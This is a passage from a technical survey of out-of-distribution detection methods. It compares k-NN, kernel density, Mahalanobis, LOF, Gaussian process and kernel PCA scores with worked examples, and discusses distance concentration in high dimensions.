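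On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the OOD set, softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 67.5%. The Mahalanobis score on the last layer's features reduced this to 45.5%. Lee and colleagues reached 3.6% by also changing each image slightly to raise its score and combining scores from several layers. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that researchers have since switched to using only the features just before the class scores.

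### What the methods store and compute

For ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, the approximate requirements are as follows.

| | k-NN distance | Kernel density | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption behind the density | Nearly constant out to the k-th neighbour | One bandwidth suits every region | Each class is one Gaussian cloud, with the same covariance for all |
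| Numbers stored | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion | 6.2 million |
| Multiplications per new image | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion | 6.2 million |
| Setting to choose | k | h | None |

The figures for k-NN and kernel density are for an exact comparison with every training point. Approximate search needs far fewer operations. Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, kept 1.2 million vectors of 1,536 features in memory and reported that this required 5 GB, although the vectors would take about 7 GB as ordinary 32-bit numbers. Either amount is manageable on a workstation but awkward on a phone.

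The Mahalanobis figure assumes an efficient implementation, which rescales the new vector once and then compares it with 1,000 rescaled means. In Sun and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector was the slowest, at 36 milliseconds per image, against 10 for k-NN and 7 for softmax confidence. The formula doesn't require it to be this slow, so the implementation is probably the cause. A more basic problem is that Σ must have an inverse. If the features hardly vary in some direction, Σ⁻¹ contains very large numbers and rounding errors can dominate the score.

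### Two test points that divide the scores

Suppose a network computes only two features and we use them without normalising. The training set has three cats at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and three dogs at (10, −4), (10, 0) and (10, 4). Neighbouring cats are 1 unit apart and neighbouring dogs are 4 units apart. Test point P is at (2, 0), 1 unit beyond the last cat. Test point Q is at (10, 2), halfway between two dogs.

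**k-NN with k = 2** estimates density from the distance to the second-nearest training point. The three nearest training points are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from P, and at 2, 2 and 6 from Q. The second-nearest is at distance 2 in both cases, so both points have an estimated density of 1/(6 × 4π) = 0.0133.

For **kernel density** with h = 1, the kernel values add up to e^(−0.5) + e^(−2) + e^(−4.5) = 0.753 for P and e^(−2) + e^(−2) + e^(−18) = 0.271 for Q. The other class is too far away to contribute. Dividing by 6 × 2π gives densities of 0.0200 and 0.0072.

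**Mahalanobis.** The class means are (0, 0) and (10, 0). The squared deviations from these means add up to 2 horizontally, all from the cats, and 32 vertically, all from the dogs. Dividing by the six training points gives shared variances of 1/3 and 16/3, and the covariance between the two features is zero. A point displaced from a mean by (a, b) therefore has a squared distance of 3a² + 3b²/16, which is 3 × 2² = 12 for P and 3 × 2²/16 = 0.75 for Q.

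| Score | P, just past the cats | Q, between two dogs | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to 2nd neighbour | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Kernel density | 0.0200 | 0.0072 | P |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 12 | 0.75 | Q |

The k-NN score depends on only one distance, so it does not reflect how close P is to its nearest cat. With k = 1 or k = 3, it would have ranked P as more familiar. In the kernel sum, a neighbour at distance 1 counts 4.5 times as much as one at distance 2, which is enough to rank P as more familiar. The Mahalanobis score does not use distances to individual training points. It ranks Q as more familiar because P lies far out compared with the horizontal spread of the data, while Q is well within the vertical spread.

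The shared covariance also has a drawback. A test point at (0, 2), directly above the middle cat, gets a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.75, the same as Q, because the method applies the same vertical spread to both classes, even though all of it comes from the dogs.

### Comparing a distance with the neighbours' own distances

P and Q tie under k-NN, even though a distance of 2 is large among the cats and small among the dogs. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the problem with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a stray point near the tight one. If the stray point is closer to the tight cluster than the loose points are to one another, no single cut-off on distance can flag it without also flagging loose points. The paper's local outlier factor (LOF) instead compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. The reachability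 distance from a point p to a neighbour o is the distance between them or o's distance to its own k-th neighbour, whichever is larger. Using the larger distance smooths out chance differences among close points. The local density of p is 1 divided by its average reachability distance to its k neighbours, and LOF is the neighbours' average local density divided by p's own. A value near 1 means that p is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a value well above 1 marks an outlier. With k = 2, P has a local density of 1/2 and its neighbours have 2/3 and 1/2, so its LOF is 1.17. Q has a local density of 1/6 and its neighbours have 1/8 and 1/6, so its LOF is 0.88. LOF therefore rates P as more outlying than Q.

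### The 2022 comparison of k-NN and Mahalanobis distance

Before 2022, Ramalho and Miranda had already compared neighbour distances with Mahalanobis distance for OOD detection on an ImageNet classifier. On 30,000 images from other ImageNet classes, Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC, 0.835 against 0.816 for the average neighbour distance. On images of house numbers, the average neighbour distance did better, with 0.932 against 0.906.

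Sun and colleagues supported k-NN with larger experiments. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and applied both scores to each network. They also repeated the tests with supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. The table gives FPR95 averaged over five OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

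| Training data | Training method | k-NN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 29.15% | 37.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 11.07% | 16.52% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 54.68% | 87.43% |
| ImageNet | Contrastive | 38.47% | 63.24% |

The k-NN score did better in every comparison. On ImageNet, it worked almost as well with a random 1% of the training images as with all of them. It also did better on a vision transformer, a different type of network, averaging 38% against 63% for Mahalanobis distance.

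Results varied considerably between OOD sets. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance beat k-NN on three of the five sets. On house numbers, its FPR95 was 9%, against 28% for k-NN. Its average was worse because it did very badly on two sets of scenes. On ImageNet with ordinary training, k-NN had a lower average FPR95 than softmax confidence (54.68% against 66.95%) because of one set, Textures, where k-NN's was 11% and softmax's was 68%. On average across the other three sets, softmax was slightly better.

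Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the features of each class not being Gaussian. They ran the Henze–Zirkler test of normality, which rejected the Gaussian assumption for each class at the 5% level. They add that ImageNet's thousand varied classes make the assumption even less plausible there. The test only weakly supports their explanation, because with a thousand or more images per class it can reject the assumption even when the features are only slightly non-Gaussian, and it doesn't measure how much the departure harms detection. Müller and Hein later found the opposite ranking, with Mahalanobis distance ahead of k-NN on average across 44 ImageNet networks.

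Results on text give neither method a clear advantage. In *FLatS*, Lin and Gu (2023) trained a language model to sort users' requests by intent and tested it on unfamiliar kinds of requests. Averaged over their four datasets, FPR95 was similar for Mahalanobis distance (17.2%), k-NN (17.4%) and LOF (18.5%), and far below the 45.7% for softmax confidence. LOF did much worse than k-NN in Sun and colleagues' tests on contrastively trained CIFAR-10 features, with an FPR95 of 40% against 11%, so correcting for local density does not always improve detection.

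Lin and Gu also tried to estimate the density of OOD inputs instead of assuming that they are spread evenly. They used Wikipedia text as a stand-in for unfamiliar requests. Subtracting half the k-NN distance to that text from the k-NN distance to the training data lowered average FPR95 from 17.4% to 14.9%. That drop is larger than any difference between the three distance scores.

### When a k-NN threshold matches Bayes' rule

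Sun and colleagues' proof that a k-NN threshold can match Bayes' rule takes only a few lines. Let c₀ be the constant density of OOD inputs, and accept an input when its estimated probability of being ID is at least β. Rearranging Bayes' rule, with ε again the share of OOD inputs, turns this condition into a cut-off on the estimated ID density:

p̂_in(z) ≥ βεc₀ / ((1 − β)(1 − ε))

For normalised vectors with m features, their k-NN estimate is p̂_in(z) = k / (c_b N r_k^(m−1)), where c_b is a constant from the volume formula. (They use k in place of k − 1.) Substituting this gives a cut-off on distance:

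r_k(z) ≤ [(1 − β)(1 − ε)k / (βε c_b N c₀)]^(1/(m−1))

The two conditions accept the same inputs. The theorem also assumes that no OOD inputs fall above the density cut-off, but this doesn't affect the decisions, because the rule accepts everything above the cut-off anyway. The result does depend on the OOD density being constant across the less dense regions.

The equivalence follows from algebra, and a similar one holds for any density estimate that falls steadily as the distance grows. It does not show that the estimated density is close to the true one. To support that, Sun and colleagues cite Zhao and Lai's result that the average error shrinks in line with (k/N)^(1/(m−1)) + 1/√k. With the CIFAR-10 settings of k = 50, N = 50,000 and m = 512, the first term is 0.987, compared with 0 in the limit of unlimited data, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about accuracy with these settings.

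People also can't use the formula to set the threshold, because ε and c₀ are unknown in practice. The usual threshold, which 95% of ID inputs pass, corresponds to some value of β, but that value can't be determined without ε and c₀.

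## How the kernel and its length scale decide what counts as near

A kernel density estimate requires choosing the shape of the bump around each training point and its bandwidth h. Statisticians usually consider the shape relatively unimportant and the bandwidth crucial, as *Non-Parametric Inference in Astrophysics* puts it. In a Gaussian process, which also uses a kernel, the shape matters a great deal too, because it determines the model's assumptions where there is no data.

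### Bandwidths that are too narrow or too wide

The average squared error of a kernel density estimate has two parts. One comes from blurring the density and grows as h⁴, where h is the bandwidth, or width of the kernel. The other comes from the estimate's dependence on which points happened to be sampled, and it grows as 1/(Nh^d) when h shrinks, for N points in d dimensions. Chen shows that the shape of the kernel affects the error only through two constants. In one dimension, the formula implies that a Gaussian kernel at its best bandwidth has an error about 4% above that of the optimal shape, an upside-down parabola, and a flat box has an error about 6% above it.

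These averages barely reflect errors in sparse regions, where a detector has to work, because squared errors there are tiny. A flat or parabolic kernel is zero beyond its edge, so every input out of reach of all the training points gets a density of exactly zero, however far away it is. A Gaussian kernel never reaches zero, so it can still rank these inputs.

The bandwidth can completely change how test points rank by estimated density. Suppose the training points are 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. The table gives the Gaussian kernel density estimate at three test points.

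| Bandwidth | At 1.5, inside a group | At 2.3, just outside it | At 5, in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.1 | 0.000005 | 0.0074 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁶ |
| h = 1 | 0.139 | 0.097 | 0.0015 |
| h = 5 | 0.052 | 0.055 | 0.058 |

A bandwidth of h = 1 ranks the three points sensibly. With h = 0.1 (under-smoothing), the bumps barely overlap, and the estimated density is about 1,500 times lower at the point inside the group than at the one outside it. With h = 5 (over-smoothing), the two groups merge into a single peak in the empty gap between them, which reverses the ranking given by h = 1.

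When the length scale h is tiny, the nearest training point outweighs the others, so the kernel score gives the same ranking as k-nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1. When h is huge, exp(−r²/2h²) is close to 1 − r²/2h², so the ranking depends only on the sum of squared distances to the training points. That sum is smallest at the mean of the training data, which here is 5. Even moderate over-smoothing raises the density estimate between groups and lowers it at the peaks, so an OOD input between two classes becomes harder to detect.

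The best bandwidth depends on the curvature of the unknown density, so it has to be estimated too. Chen lists rules of thumb, cross-validation and "plug-in" methods, most of which aim to minimise the average squared error. The choice of kernel matters more for selecting the bandwidth than for estimating the density. *Indirect Cross-validation for Density Estimation* (2008) reports that cross-validation with a Gaussian kernel gives highly variable bandwidths, and that certain other kernels make it much more stable. None of these methods uses OOD inputs, so the bandwidth they select may not be the best for detection.

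### The variance of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, a wide range of curves is possible. The training points favour the curves that pass close to them, and the prediction is uncertain wherever the remaining curves disagree. The kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the heights of the curve at x and x′ go together, and so how far the evidence from one training point reaches. After training, the variance at an input x is

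σ²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x,X)[K + s²I]⁻¹k(X,x)

Here X stands for the N training inputs, k(x,X) for the kernel values between x and each of them, and K for the N × N matrix of kernel values among the training inputs. The label noise has variance s², and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is how much the training data reduce it. The labels do not appear in the formula, so for a fixed kernel the variance depends only on where the inputs lie.

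With an RBF kernel, exp(−r²/2l²), and a single training point at distance r, the formula becomes

σ² = 1 − exp(−r²/l²)/(1 + s²)

With s² = 0.01 and a test point at distance 3 from the training point, a length scale l of 1 gives a variance of about 0.9999, almost the full prior value of 1. With l = 10, the variance is about 0.095, so the same test point counts as near. For any l, the variance reaches half its maximum at about 0.83 length scales from the training point.

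With one training point, changing the length scale l alters the variance but not the ranking of inputs by variance, which always follows distance from that point. With several training points, changing l can alter the ranking too. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the variance rounds to exactly 1 beyond about six length scales from the data, so inputs that far away all tie and their ranking is lost.

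### Why the RBF variance resembles a density estimate

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, rewrite the variance as

σ²(x) = k(x,x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x,xᵢ)

where the weights βᵢ(x) come from multiplying [K + s²I]⁻¹ by k(X,x). For an RBF kernel, the first term is the same everywhere. The second is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points, much like a kernel density estimate. Uncertainty therefore starts high everywhere and falls only near the data.

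The resemblance is closest when the training points lie many length scales apart. K is then almost the identity matrix, and the variance is approximately 1 − Σᵢ exp(−rᵢ²/l²)/(1 + s²), where rᵢ is the distance to training point i. Each term in the sum is a Gaussian bump with bandwidth l/√2.

Crowded training points can affect the sum of the bumps much more than the variance of a Gaussian process. If 100 copies replace the single training point in the earlier example, the sum becomes 100 times larger, but the variance one length scale away falls only from 0.636 to 0.632. When there is little label noise, the variance depends mostly on whether any training points are nearby, and very little on how many.

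The weights can also be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state that they are not. With training points at 0 and 1, l = 2 and s² = 0.01, the weights for a test point at 2 are −0.69 and 1.48. These weights extrapolate the trend between the two training points, which no density estimate does.

### The kernels of very wide neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over settings of its weights, rather than the single setting of an ordinary network. Its epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement among the networks that remain plausible after training. Researchers often assume that these networks agree near the training data and disagree elsewhere.

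D'Angelo and Henning question this assumption with a thought experiment in which only two functions are possible, and they differ at every input. Once the data identify the right one, no epistemic uncertainty remains anywhere, even far from the data. Uncertainty on OOD inputs therefore depends on how varied the possible functions were to begin with.

For neural networks, the architecture and the prior on the weights determine this variety. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, a Bayesian network with suitably scaled weights turns into a Gaussian process, whose kernel depends on the activation function. Inference for regression is then exact, so poor detection cannot be the fault of an approximation. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the kernel is

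k(x,x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) · √(k₀(x,x) k₀(x′,x′)) · [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

where k₀(x,x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/d and cos θ = k₀(x,x′)/√(k₀(x,x) k₀(x′,x′)). The prior variances of the weights and biases are σ_w² and σ_b², and d is the number of input coordinates.

The analogy with a density estimate holds only if the prior variance k(x,x) is the same everywhere and k(x,x′) falls as the distance between x and x′ grows. The ReLU kernel meets neither condition. With two coordinates and the weight and bias variances both set to 1, k(x,x) is 1.5 at the origin and 9.5 at (4, 4). When x and x′ are both at (2, 2), k(x,x′) is 3.5, but it rises to 5.5 when x′ moves to (4, 4).

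D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 20 points from two clouds, centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2). All the kernels they tried predicted the labels well near the data, but their uncertainties elsewhere differed greatly. In a simplified version with one training point at each centre and s² = 0.02, the ReLU kernel above gives a variance of 0.36 at the empty midpoint, about a quarter of its prior value there. An RBF kernel with l = 1 gives 0.999, almost all of its prior value. In a second experiment, the data formed two concentric rings. Of the kernels and networks compared, only the RBF kernel and networks of RBF units gave high uncertainty both in the centre and between the rings.

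Two other activation functions come closer to the RBF kernel:

- A network with cosine activations has a kernel equal to a constant, plus an RBF term with length scale √d/σ_w, plus a term that quickly vanishes away from the origin. Its uncertainty looks almost the same as that of the RBF kernel.
- A network whose hidden units are themselves RBF bumps has an RBF kernel multiplied by a factor that shrinks with distance from the origin. Its prior variance therefore fades far out, and so does its uncertainty. Spreading the centres of the bumps more widely reduces this problem.

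Exact inference is impossible for real, finite-width networks, so D'Angelo and Henning used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approaches the exact answer if it runs long enough. Even with moderately wide layers, the uncertainty resembled that of the matching infinite network. The same ReLU problem appeared when they replaced regression with classification. Two priors on the weights that fitted the data equally well could also give very different uncertainty away from the data.

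These experiments had one or two input coordinates. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe acknowledged in an earlier workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021), that their evidence was limited to low-dimensional problems.

### On images of digits, the RBF kernel loses its advantage

D'Angelo and Henning next ran experiments on SplitMNIST, which divides images of the ten handwritten digits into five pairs. For each pair, they trained a Gaussian process on the raw pixels of 1,000 images. They used the other eight digits as near-OOD images and photographs of clothing as far-OOD images. The table lists averages over the five pairs, in order of length scale. The length scale given for cosine networks, √d/σ_w with d = 784 pixels, ignores the smaller terms in their kernel.

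| Kernel | Length scale | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Cosine network | about 2.8 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |
| RBF | 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Cosine network | about 8.9 | 99.48% | 0.885 | 0.988 |
| RBF | 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Cosine network | about 28 | 98.88% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| ReLU network | none | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

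The ReLU kernel looked unsuitable in two dimensions, but it detected clothing better than the others did and digits about as well as most. Detection of clothing improved steadily as the length scale increased, while detection of other digits peaked at a length scale of around 3 to 5. Apart from the poor result at l = 1, the differences on digits are small, and AUROC varied by about 0.06 between pairs.

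Any length scale l short enough to keep all the OOD images outside the low-uncertainty region also leaves out some familiar test images. D'Angelo and Henning found that some OOD images were closer to the training images in pixel distance than some familiar test images were. They suggest that a distance reflecting similarity between images might help, but point out that the density analogy is likely to fail in high dimensions.

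Within flat slices through the space of images, ReLU uncertainty was lowest at points that barely looked like digits. One clothing image also had much lower uncertainty than one familiar test digit. The ReLU result therefore does not mean that ReLU uncertainty follows the data.

### Good predictions against noticing novelty

An RBF kernel gives high uncertainty far from the training data because it assumes little about the function beyond smoothness. Adding correct knowledge about the function can improve predictions and remove that uncertainty. D'Angelo and Henning illustrated this by comparing an RBF kernel with a periodic one on 35 noisy samples of a sine wave, taken between 0 and 12.5, or about two periods. The periodic kernel treats inputs a whole number of periods apart as the same input.

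| | RBF kernel | Periodic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared test error | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Log marginal likelihood | −27.6 | −23.5 |
| Uncertainty far from the data | High | Low |

The marginal likelihood, a standard criterion for choosing kernels, is the probability that the model gives to the training labels before it is conditioned on them. Here it is about 58 times higher for the periodic kernel. Choosing by either accuracy or marginal likelihood would therefore select the periodic kernel. That kernel can't detect unfamiliar inputs, because it gives an input 100 periods beyond the training data exactly the same variance as the matching input within the data.

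D'Angelo and Henning argue that the conflict goes beyond this example. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on a model's true error. The bound rises with the error on the training data and with how far training moves the distribution over functions from its prior. A prior restricted to functions of the right kind needs to move less, which lowers the bound. But high uncertainty on OOD inputs requires a prior broad enough to include many functions that disagree there.

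Whether the periodic model's confidence is a fault depends on what the score is for. If the score is meant to warn of wrong predictions, a warning far from the training data would be a false alarm when the pattern continues there, because the model's predictions are right. The blurred photograph of a dog is a similar case. But if the score is meant to flag inputs unlike the training data, the periodic model fails, however accurate its predictions are.

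The assumption behind the confidence also needs support from outside the data, because two periods of a sine wave are not enough to establish that the pattern continues for another hundred. The variance is calculated as if the kernel were correct, and averaging over both kernels increases it only slightly. If the two start out equally probable, the factor of 58 leaves the RBF kernel with a weight of 1.7%. With a prior variance of 1 and a wave of height 1, averaging then adds at most 0.034 to the variance far from the data. Extrapolation like this is reasonable when there is independent evidence for the pattern, such as a known daily cycle. Otherwise, a separate familiarity score is safer.

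### How labels set the length scale

Practitioners usually choose the length scale by maximising the log marginal likelihood:

log p(y|X) = −½ yᵀ[K + s²I]⁻¹y − ½ log|K + s²I| − (N/2) log 2π

The first term rewards kernels that fit the labels y, and the second penalises kernels that would also have fitted many other sets of labels. The labels affect the variance through the fitted length scale, although they do not appear in the variance formula itself.

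For example, suppose the training points are at 0 and 1, s² = 0.01, and the choice is between l = 1 and l = 10. If both labels are 1, the data are about 5 times as probable under l = 10. If the labels are 1 and −1, the function must change quickly, and the data are about 10²⁷ times as probable under l = 1. With the more probable l in each case, the variance at a test point at 4 is 0.08 for the matching labels and 0.9998 for the opposite labels, even though the training inputs, and hence their density, are the same. Fitting l for accuracy matches it to the distance over which labels change, but a detector needs a length scale based on how far the inputs extend.

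This problem is particularly clear when every label is the same. In *GP-Adapter*, Saito, Ogata and Hiroi (2026) build a detector on features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They fit a separate Gaussian process to each class, using at most 16 images and giving each image the target value 1. An OOD image should be far from every class and so have a similarly high variance for all of them, while a familiar image should have a low variance for at least one. Their score therefore combines softmax confidence with the spread of the variances across classes.

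With constant targets and almost no label noise, the likelihood tends to be highest at long length scales, under which nearly every input counts as close to the training data. Saito and colleagues discard every length scale whose log marginal likelihood is above −5 and take the best of the rest. They describe this cap, which in effect deliberately rejects the length scales that fit best, as a guard against overfitting.

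In *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024) fit a separate length scale to each feature. For each class, a Gaussian process learns to reproduce the network's class score from the features of an earlier layer. The detector compares its prediction for a new input with its predictions for training inputs of the same class. They use only in-distribution data. They set the threshold on examples held out from the fit because a noise-free Gaussian process has zero variance at its training points.

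Using a separate length scale for each feature helps the model ignore features that do not affect the class score, because maximum likelihood tends to give those features long length scales. But an OOD input that differs from the training data only in those features will then count as near the training data.

### Changing only the kernel on fixed features

So far, changing the kernel has usually meant changing the predictive model too. Kernel PCA detectors allow a cleaner comparison of kernels because they leave the trained network and its features unchanged. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training features vary most. The detector rebuilds a new feature vector using only those directions, and the OOD score is the size of the part it cannot rebuild. Kernel PCA does the same after applying a mapping φ for which k(z,z′) = φ(z)·φ(z′), so the kernel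 determines which patterns count as typical.

In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Fang, Tao and colleagues compared kernels on the features of one ImageNet network, a ResNet-50. They had introduced their preferred kernel in a 2024 conference version of the same title, basing it on two parts of the k-nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues. A cosine kernel reproduces the detector's division of each feature vector by its length, and a Gaussian (RBF) kernel then reproduces the detector's use of Euclidean distance.

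An exact calculation would need a matrix with 1.28 million rows and columns, so the paper uses two approximations. One replaces the kernel with 4,096 random features, and the other compares each input with 2,048 training images called landmarks. The table gives FPR95 averaged over four OOD sets.

| Kernel | Random features | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PCA) | 84.4% | – |
| Cosine | 58.4% (exact) | – |
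| Cosine, then polynomial | 68.0% | 58.4% |
| Cosine, then Laplacian | 62.5% | 54.1% |
| Cosine, then Gaussian | 48.6% | 38.2% |

The Laplacian kernel uses the sum of absolute differences between features instead of Euclidean distance. Compared with the cosine kernel alone, it made detection worse when approximated with random features but better when approximated with landmarks. The Gaussian kernel improved detection with both approximations.

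The 38.2% overstates the effect of the kernel, because Fang and colleagues chose as landmarks the training images on which the network was least confident. Landmarks chosen at random gave 49.9%, close to the 48.6% from random features. Adding the Gaussian kernel therefore accounts for about 9 percentage points of the drop from the cosine kernel's 58.4%, and the choice of landmarks accounts for most of the rest. Their explanation is that low-confidence images lie near the edge of the training data, where random landmarks leave gaps.

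With random features, the Gaussian kernel lowered FPR95 on iNaturalist and both sets of scenes but raised it on Textures from 8.3% to 9.0%. The benefit also depends on the network. On a vision transformer, the random-feature version had an FPR95 of 51.3%, slightly worse than the 49.8% for softmax confidence.

The Gaussian kernel's width needs careful tuning because widths that are too small or too large fail much as they do in density estimation. A kernel that is too narrow gives every pair of training images a similarity near zero, leaving no shared patterns to find, while one that is too wide makes the method approach ordinary PCA. Fang and colleagues found that the landmark version was much more sensitive to the width, and they list the need for tuning as a limitation.

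They also tried learning the length scale from the class labels, using a Gaussian process classifier on the same features. FPR95 fell from 48.6% to 42.4% with random features, although the learned version used half as many, and from 38.2% to 32.3% with landmarks. Fitting the length scale for classification can thus improve detection. One likely reason is that separating a thousand classes rules out very long length scales, whereas identical labels encourage them. A small network trained without labels to compress and rebuild the familiar features had an FPR95 of 60.2%, worse than the cosine kernel alone.

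## Why distances lose contrast in high dimensions

A distance score is useful only if some distances are clearly shorter than others. As the number of coordinates grows, the distances from a point to all other points tend to become nearly equal, an effect called distance concentration. Feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, so researchers often cite this effect as a reason to distrust distance-based detectors. The harm depends on how the data vary across the coordinates and which distances the detector compares.

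### The concentration theorem

The standard result comes from a paper on database search, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* Take a fixed number of data points, drawn independently from one distribution in d dimensions, and an independent query point. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point, and let D_min and D_max be the distances to the nearest and farthest points. Suppose that for some constant p > 0

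Var(D^p) / (E[D^p])² → 0 as d → ∞

Then, for every ε > 0, the probability that D_max ≤ (1 + ε)D_min approaches 1.

The proof starts by dividing D^p by its mean, which gives a quantity with mean 1 and, by the condition, a variance that shrinks to 0. By Chebyshev's inequality, it is close to 1 with probability approaching 1. The number of points is fixed, so the same holds for all of them at once. The largest and smallest values therefore both approach 1, and so does D_max/D_min.

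Independent, identically distributed coordinates meet the condition because the squared Euclidean distance is then a sum of d independent terms. Its mean grows like d and its standard deviation only like √d. For two standard Gaussian points, the squared distance has mean 2d and variance 8d, so the ratio in the condition (with p = 2) is 2/d. At d = 1,000, squared distances are typically within about 89 of 2,000, so the distances vary by only about 2%.

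Beyer and colleagues measured how quickly contrast falls as dimension increases by placing a million points at random in a cube. In one dimension, the farthest point was about 10⁷ times as far from a query as the nearest. This ratio was about a million times smaller in 10 dimensions and only 4 in 20 dimensions. Contrast was higher in a set of 13,500 real images described by 64 colour features, where only 15% of queries had at least half of the data within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour.

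The theorem concerns the ratio of distances. Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000), in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, showed that the difference D_max − D_min need not shrink to zero as the dimension d grows. For Euclidean distance, it approaches a constant, and the ratio approaches 1 only because D_min keeps growing. For Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute coordinate differences, D_max − D_min grows like √d.

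### Where neighbours stay meaningful

Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*, proved the converse. If D_max/D_min approaches 1, the ratio in the variance condition must approach 0, provided the sample is large enough for the mean of D^p to lie between its smallest and largest observed values. Distances therefore keep their contrast when the ratio in the variance condition does not approach 0, however many coordinates there are.

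Correlated coordinates can preserve contrast by keeping the variance of the squared distance, divided by the square of its mean, above 0 as dimension grows. In the simplest model that Durrant and Kabán study, each coordinate combines a shared hidden factor y with independent noise. If y is standard normal, each coordinate is y plus noise of variance 1, and distances are measured from the origin, the ratio approaches 2/(1 + 1)² = 0.5. If only one coordinate in ten contains y and the rest are pure noise, it approaches 2/(1 + 10)² ≈ 0.017. If the number of coordinates containing y stays fixed while pure noise coordinates are added, the ratio falls to 0 and the distances concentrate.

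For Gaussian data, a single number summarises these cases. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances along the principal directions of the data. The ratio for the squared distance between two points is then 2/D_eff, where

D_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

This quantity, the participation ratio, equals d when all the variances are equal and is close to 1 when one direction dominates. Relative to their mean, distances vary as much as they would with D_eff independent coordinates of equal variance. One example from Beyer and colleagues has independent coordinates with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It satisfies the variance condition, so its distances concentrate as the number of coordinates grows, but 1,000 such coordinates have a D_eff of only 34.

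Many hidden factors do not always cause concentration either. Durrant and Kabán simulated data in which the number of factors grew with the number of coordinates, and the distances kept their contrast. However, they drew all the weights linking factors to coordinates from the range 0 to 3. Such positive weights put roughly three quarters of the variance in one shared direction, so D_eff stays below 2. The number of factors can therefore be a poor guide to concentration, but the example does not show that data with many equally important directions avoid it.

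Distances also keep their contrast when a query belongs to a tight cluster, because the other points in that cluster are much closer than the rest. Beyer and colleagues point out that this no longer holds if the query lies in no cluster, since choosing the nearest cluster is then as unstable as choosing the nearest point. OOD inputs fit this description well, but that need not harm a detector. An aeroplane may be about equally far from the cats and the dogs, and still be much farther from both than a new cat is from the cats.

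### Intrinsic dimension and how to estimate it

The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which data vary near a point. Each point on a crumpled sheet of paper has three coordinates, but within a small patch of the sheet, points vary in only two directions. Beyer and colleagues confirmed that points on a flat plane behave like two-dimensional data however many coordinates describe them.

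Neighbour distances can reveal this number. If the density is roughly constant near a point z, the number of training points within a small radius r grows like r^D, where D now stands for the intrinsic dimension. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) gives the resulting estimator, due to Levina and Bickel, in terms of the distances R₁ ≤ … ≤ R_k from z to its k nearest neighbours:

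D̂(z) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j=1}^{k−1} ln(R_k/R_j) ]⁻¹

If the three nearest neighbours are at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the logarithms of the ratios of the largest distance to the other two are 0.69 and 0.22. Their average is 0.46, and its reciprocal gives an estimated intrinsic dimension of 2.2. Distances of 0.95, 0.98 and 1 give an estimate of 28. Nearly equal neighbour distances are a sign of high intrinsic dimension.

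Three neighbours give a very noisy estimate, so researchers use more neighbours and combine the results from many points. According to *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025), Levina and Bickel took the ordinary average of the local estimates, but maximum likelihood requires the harmonic mean, which averages the bracketed quantities before inverting. TwoNN, a popular alternative, uses only the ratio of the first two neighbour distances (*A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, 2026).

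The features of trained classifiers often vary mostly along a few directions. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that, in classifiers trained on a single kind of image, about C − 1 directions account for 80–95% of the variance, where C is the number of classes. If nine directions shared 90% of the variance equally in a ten-class network, D_eff would be about 11, even with 512 features. But much of that variance is between classes, and a k-NN detector mostly compares distances within a class, where the variance may be spread more evenly.

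### Signal and noise in a distance score

The theorem is about the distances from one query to many data points. A detector instead reduces each input to one number and compares that number across inputs. It works if OOD inputs raise the number by more than it normally varies among ID inputs.

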